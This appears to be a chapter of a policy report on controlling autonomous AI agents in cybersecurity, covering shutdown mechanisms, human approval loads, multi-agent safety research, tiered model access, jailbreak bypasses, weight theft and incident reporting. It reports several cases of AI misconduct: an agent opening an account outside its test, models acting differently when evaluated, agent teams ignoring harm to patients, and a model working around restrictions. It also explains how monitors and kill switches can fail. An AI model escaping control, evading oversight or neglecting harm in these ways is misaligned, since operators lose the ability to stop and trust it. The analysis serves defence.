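Ending an agent's main program may not stop all of its activity. Its helpers may have their own access tokens, a scheduled job may restart it, and a rented machine in another country may continue a task. For agents used in cyber defence, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) recommends live monitoring and a way to interrupt or halt them. The halt has to reach the helpers, scheduled jobs and rented machines as well as the main program.

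To stop an agent thoroughly, the operator would first revoke its credentials and those of its helpers, because a helper that nobody knew about can do little on Fennick's systems without one. The operator can then shut down the helpers and the main agent, and cancel scheduled jobs and rented machines. This is much easier if records were made in advance. The joint guidance recommends keeping a register of approved agents and having systems refuse any agent or key that is not on it. It also recommends forbidding agents to pass their permissions to other agents unless the grant expires and is recorded.

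An agent that takes 2,000 actions an hour will take about 330 more if people need ten minutes to notice a problem and stop it. Short-lived access tokens provide a backup. If each token lasts 15 minutes and the issuing system refuses to renew it, the agent loses its access even if the command to stop never arrives. The agent could still take up to 500 more actions before its token expires, so operators also need a way to stop it quickly.

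Neither method covers access that the agent obtained elsewhere. Claude Mythos 5 opened an account outside its test, and revoking every credential that Anthropic had issued would not have closed it. Stopping an agent mid-task can also cause damage. An agent halted after deleting the old firewall rules but before writing the new ones could leave Fennick more exposed than if it had finished.

These difficulties are greatest for a military agent on a foreign network, where its operators control neither the machines nor the credentials. The HACCA report, the 2026 study that warned of an accidental nuclear crisis, suggests a hidden shutdown trigger known only to the operator, and a monitoring agent with more power than the main agent that can destroy it after signs of tampering or odd behaviour. Both ideas are untested. An enemy who discovered the trigger could use it, and a monitor that runs on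 the same model may make the same mistakes as the main agent. The report recommends designing the mechanism to shut the agent down in doubtful cases, even though some operations would fail as a result. This seems right, because losing an operation usually does less harm than losing control of the agent.

### Forty decisions an hour

A person who had to approve all 2,000 actions an hour would have 1.8 seconds for each. If 2% of the actions are irreversible and only those need approval, the reviewer has 40 decisions an hour, or one every 90 seconds. One person could barely keep up, even without breaks. But if a proper check takes five minutes, each hour's decisions take 200 minutes, so Fennick needs four reviewers on duty at any time. With 40-hour weeks, it would have to employ about 17 people to cover nights and weekends.

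These numbers hold only if someone has sorted the actions correctly. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say that designers or operators, not the agent, must decide which actions need approval. Their rules for this will still contain mistakes. If the rules miss one irreversible action in 20, two an hour go ahead without review. If they also wrongly flag 3% of the 1,960 reversible actions, about 59 more requests arrive each hour, leaving the reviewer about 37 seconds per request.

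Reviewers' attention is probably a bigger problem than their time. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, a reviewer who handles 40 an hour will see one about every 25 working hours, after approving nearly a thousand harmless ones. Fennick's duty manager had approved only 200 by the time their judgement was in doubt. Planted bad requests would test these reviewers too, though each one takes some of their time.

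Approval works better when it depends on the type of action. The guidance recommends classifying actions by likely impact and whether they can be undone. Fennick might use the following classes.

| Type of action | Example | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| Reading harmless data | Checking which machines are running | None, but the system logs it |
| A small change that software can undo | Locking an account for 15 minutes | Given in advance, up to an hourly limit |
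| An irreversible change of a familiar kind | Deleting bookings more than seven years old | A person approves the rule and later checks a sample |
| A serious or unfamiliar change | Sending the bid outside the company | A person approves each one |

If 30 of the 40 irreversible actions each hour are of familiar kinds that a person can approve by rule, only 10 need individual approval, and the reviewer has six minutes for each. But a rule that allows the deletion of old bookings relies on the dates in the database, so an intruder who can change those dates can use the rule to delete this season's bookings.

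Fennick can also redesign its systems so that fewer actions are irreversible. A deleted file can go to a store that the agent cannot empty, and a payment can wait 24 hours before it leaves the bank. Fewer actions then need approval, without giving the agent more power, but someone still has to notice a mistaken payment within the 24 hours.

Reversible steps can together cause irreversible harm. If an agent opens a connection through the firewall and closes it ten minutes later, each change is easy to undo, but an intruder may have copied a confidential bid in between. A system that classifies each action separately by whether it can be undone would miss this.

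### Who is responsible in a team of agents

To save reviewers' time, the guidance suggests that several agents approve moderate-risk actions, and that a person also approve the most serious ones. Research on teams of agents gives some reason to doubt the advice about moderate-risk actions.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared agents working alone with teams of one manager and eight programmers, all running the same Claude model. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient. Catching 95% of the cases in the test group would have cost at least $1,445 per patient, so the agents had to choose between meeting the safety target and staying within the cost limit.

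The teams usually chose worse than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the catch rate of programs written by teams was 59 percentage points lower than that of programs written by a single agent. The gap was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and about 1 point for Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, recommending news articles while avoiding misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. A company therefore cannot predict how a team will behave from tests of one agent, or even from tests of the same team on another task.

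The researchers suspected diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. To measure it, they had Sonnet 4.6 read every agent's transcript and record whether any agent had tested the finished program, whether any had discovered harm to patients, and whether an agent that discovered harm tried to fix it, made excuses, ignored it or left it to someone else. They then calculated how much of each arrangement's advantage over an ordinary team remained after accounting for testing, discovery and attempted fixes.

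| Arrangement | Gain in cases caught, compared with an ordinary team | Gain left after accounting for the three behaviours |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 points | 3.9 points |
| Team with group chat | 12.5 points | 3.2 points |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 points | 6.4 points |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 points | 14.4 points |
| Team with both lead and document | 31.8 points | 12.0 points |

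The three behaviours account for 84% of the single agent's advantage, which is good but not conclusive evidence for diffusion of responsibility on this task. The researchers gave Sonnet the outcome of each run before the transcripts, which may have biased its judgements towards finding neglect in the bad runs, although it had to support them with quotations. On the news task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

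The most reliable remedy combined a safety lead with a safety document. The manager made one programmer responsible for the safety of the whole system, with authority to change any file, and wrote a specification of what safety required. The lead alone worked well on the sepsis task for three of the five models. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems, and neither did telling every agent that it was personally responsible. The group chat's gain in the table may be due to chance.

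Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models and no cyber tasks, but their results point to a problem with following the joint guidance. Dividing work among agents with narrow roles limits the damage that one compromised agent can do, but it can also leave nobody checking the work as a whole. A safety lead fills that gap, but a lead that may change any file has the broad access that least privilege is meant to prevent, and an intruder would want to compromise it first. Fennick might let the lead stop other agents' work but not change it. The experiments did not test a lead with only that power.

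### Testing before release

Developers can also test a model before release to assess whether it can carry out attacks and whether its safeguards hold. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic voluntarily promises the US government early access to models that substantially advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards. Anthropic has also written that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law.

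A test result applies only to the model as tested. Booz Allen found that a cheap scaffold let other models catch up with Mythos, so a laboratory that tests a model with a poor scaffold will underestimate what the model can do. The HACCA report therefore recommends testing with scaffolds as good as a capable state might build. The joint guidance also warns that agents may behave differently when they are being evaluated.

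Success rates can also be a misleading measure of danger. If a model succeeds in 2% of attempts and each attempt costs $10, a success costs $500 on average. A model that succeeds half the time at $2,000 per attempt costs $4,000 per success. A criminal who can keep trying new victims would prefer the first model, even though its lower success rate makes it look much safer.

### One model with two levels of safeguards

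Tiered access gives vetted users abilities that the public does not get. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released one model under two names. Anyone could use Claude Fable 5, while selected defenders and infrastructure companies got Claude Mythos 5, with the cyber safeguards lifted. In Fable 5, separate AI systems called classifiers look for requests about cybersecurity and other sensitive subjects. When they find one, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), OpenAI has a similar arrangement for its models with strong cyber abilities and gives unrestricted access only to vetted security researchers, government partners and corporate partners.

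Fable 5's safeguards did well in early tests. They stopped the model from making any progress on Anthropic's cyber tests, though nobody in those tests was trying to get around the safeguards. Participants in a public bounty programme then spent over 1,000 hours trying without finding a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. AISI made some progress towards one in a short trial, and Anthropic accepts that it probably cannot rule out universal jailbreaks.

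Within three days of the release, a much smaller bypass led the US government to impose export controls barring foreign nationals from both models. Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality at login, so the controls made both models unavailable to everyone. On 26 June the government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. (The Carnegie paper gives slightly later dates.) Anthropic later found that all eight other models it tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code.

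According to Anthropic, the bypass gave attackers nothing new. The company has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but US government testers also judged the safeguards extremely strong. Anthropic is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others that scores a jailbreak by how much it lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort it needs and how easy it is to find. The Amazon technique would score low on the first criterion. A scale like this might have prevented the shutdown if the government had accepted the company's scores.

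Unvetted people can gain access to a restricted model without jailbreaking it. On the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a few members of a private chat group reportedly gained access to it, partly by using details from another company's data breach. Each new partner adds employees, contractors and passwords, so expanding a programme to help more defenders also makes it easier to gain access dishonestly.

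### Monitoring, weight security and customer checks

Developers can look for misuse in the requests they receive. Anthropic now keeps all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, including traffic from business customers, to find attacks spread over many requests. The company's earlier monitoring detected the 2025 espionage campaign within about ten days, and it banned the accounts, but the group had already broken into a few organisations. Attackers can make detection harder by dividing the work among several accounts or developers. Anthropic also deletes the stored records after 30 days in almost all cases, so most records of an operation that lasts for months will be gone before it ends.

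None of these measures work if someone steals the model's weights, which are the numbers it learned in training. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model without classifiers or monitoring. The HACCA report recommends protecting the weights of the most dangerous systems against state attackers. This includes storing them on isolated machines, protecting them even while the model runs, watching for disloyal staff, and hiring experienced hackers to test the defences.

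Limiting a data centre's outgoing traffic makes a large model's weights slower to steal. The *Financial Times* has reported industry estimates that Mythos has about 8 trillion parameters, which would take up about 8 terabytes at one byte each. At a limit of 10 megabytes a second, copying them over the network would take more than nine days, giving defenders time to notice. The limit would not stop an employee from copying the weights onto a few storage drives. It also would not stop a rival from training another model on large numbers of the original's answers, a method called distillation, which Fable 5's classifiers also try to detect.

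A stolen or downloaded model still needs computers to run on. Cloud providers mostly check that a customer can pay, and ask companies for details such as a tax number. The HACCA report recommends stronger identity checks, including some designed for AI agents that open accounts or move money. Providers could then suspend or slow down suspicious customers and, in extreme cases, cut the power to the machines.

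Such checks would make it harder for a rogue agent to support itself, but only if providers cooperate. If each provider independently turns away 90% of false customers, an agent that applies to 50 of them has a 99.5% chance of being accepted by at least one (1 − 0.9^50). Sharing information about rejected applicants would lower that chance considerably, but would not help against an agent running on hijacked machines or a government with its own data centre.

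### Open-weight models and copied kits

Tiered access and misuse monitoring depend on a company controlling attackers' access to the model. Users of an open-weight model need no account that a company could close, and they can retrain the model to remove its refusals. The best open-weight models trail closed ones by several months on cyber tasks, so limiting access to a new closed model may give defenders about that long to prepare.

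Copied attack kits shorten the delay further. When ThreatBook withdrew its kit and ARTEX's developer removed the original project page, other people already had copies. An operator who has a copy needs only to connect a new model to it. The kit provides the tools and memory the model lacks, so a model that seemed safe enough to publish by itself may be more dangerous when connected to the kit.

Open weights give defenders one advantage. If they can work out which model an intruder's agent uses, they can download it and test which decoys or hidden instructions work on it, as often as they like and without alerting the intruder. The developer of a closed model might notice and block such tests. The results are less useful if the intruder has retrained the model.

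Mythos took only 31 minutes to write an exploit for a Windows flaw that was already public, according to Axios. If criminals get a similar ability six months later, the delay still gives companies six more months to speed up their patching. Developers cannot recall a model's weights after publishing them, so they should first test the model with the best available kits.

### Defenders who are refused

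Access limits also affect honest people. Anthropic reported that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions. This is a minor nuisance for most users, but Fennick's technician, who wants to know whether the flaw in the file-sharing program is exploitable, may trigger the safeguards every time.

Most classifier interventions affect honest users, as a hypothetical calculation illustrates. If one session in 1,000 is malicious, and the classifiers catch 99% of malicious sessions but also trigger in 4% of honest ones, then 100,000 sessions produce 99 correct interventions and nearly 4,000 mistaken ones, or about 40 honest users for each attacker. The classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases made this imbalance somewhat worse, because it flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Passing such requests to a weaker model is at least better than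 refusing them outright.

Vetting helps defenders who pass it, but those are more likely to be large organisations that a developer already knows. Glasswing grew from about 50 partners to about 200 within two months. That is impressive growth for a vetting programme, but it still covers a tiny number of organisations compared with the number of hospitals and waterworks. A ferry company with one technician might not know that it can apply, and a foreign agency might qualify but lose access a month later. Defenders who are refused can use open-weight models, but these are several months behind the restricted models and leave defenders in roughly the same position as criminals.

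Developers could reduce this drawback by vetting the work as well as the person. If Fennick proved that it owned its servers, for example, a developer could let the technician test those servers and nothing else. An intruder who controlled the servers could pass the same check, so Fennick would also need to confirm the request through another channel.

### Reporting incidents

Victims, cloud providers and AI developers each hold part of the evidence about agents. Hugging Face knew that an agent had broken into its systems, but OpenAI had the records showing which model it was. The HACCA report proposes fixed deadlines for reporting serious incidents, a common way of classifying them, and protected channels for technical details. A central office would compare the reports and might recognise that several seemingly unrelated break-ins were part of one campaign. Companies would also need some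 legal protection, or they might avoid looking for incidents they would have to report.

Voluntary disclosure has been useful but incomplete. Anthropic's account of the 2025 campaign did not include how often the attacks failed or exactly which methods worked, which defenders would have liked to know. Some of those details would also help other attackers, which is the reason for protected channels. Anthropic has since promised to give the US government its threat reports before publication and to notify the government of significant jailbreaks.

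Anthropic overlooked one incident for seven months, and a deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident would have done little about it. The rules would also need to require developers to search their own records regularly. Failures should count as incidents even if they hurt nobody. The false murder tip was marked as spam, but it revealed a tendency to work around restrictions, which could be serious on a network that controls pumps.

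### Executive approval and red lines

The HACCA report recommends that governments building highly autonomous agents require a president or minister to approve high-risk offensive operations, based on a written risk assessment. Legislators would oversee these operations through secret briefings and control of the budget. Officials who saw an agent behave strangely would have a formal way to report it and protection from retaliation.

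Approval at this level makes one person answerable for the risk and slows a decision that should not be rushed. It can work only for a small number of operations. If a state ran 5,000 operations a year against military networks, its leader would receive about 14 requests a day and would soon approve them as automatically as Fennick's duty manager did. Whether the measure works therefore depends largely on who decides which operations are high-risk, and agencies in a hurry will have reasons to set the threshold high.

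The report proposes red lines rather than a ban on HACCAs, on the grounds that states would probably refuse a ban, as they have for autonomous weapons. States would agree not to use autonomous agents against civilian targets or critical infrastructure, including hospitals, energy grids and nuclear command systems. This would extend UN norms that already call on states not to attack critical infrastructure but are not binding.

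Red lines would be easiest to enforce after visible damage, such as a blackout. An agent inside a power company's network could go unnoticed, and the access it needs for spying would also serve for sabotage. A rule against causing damage would therefore leave preparations for sabotage legal. A rule against entering the network at all would be safer, but states that already spy on each other's power companies would be unlikely to accept it. Neither rule would prevent an accident in which an agent disables a military satellite link without knowing that the link also carries nuclear warnings, so the risk assessment would have to check for such shared uses beforehand.

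For operations meant to destroy physical equipment, the report calls for a person to watch throughout and be able to override the agent immediately. Nobody can do that on an air-gapped network, so the rule would forbid agents from carrying out such operations there. A government that had built an agent for this purpose would be strongly tempted to avoid the rule by classifying the operation as something else.
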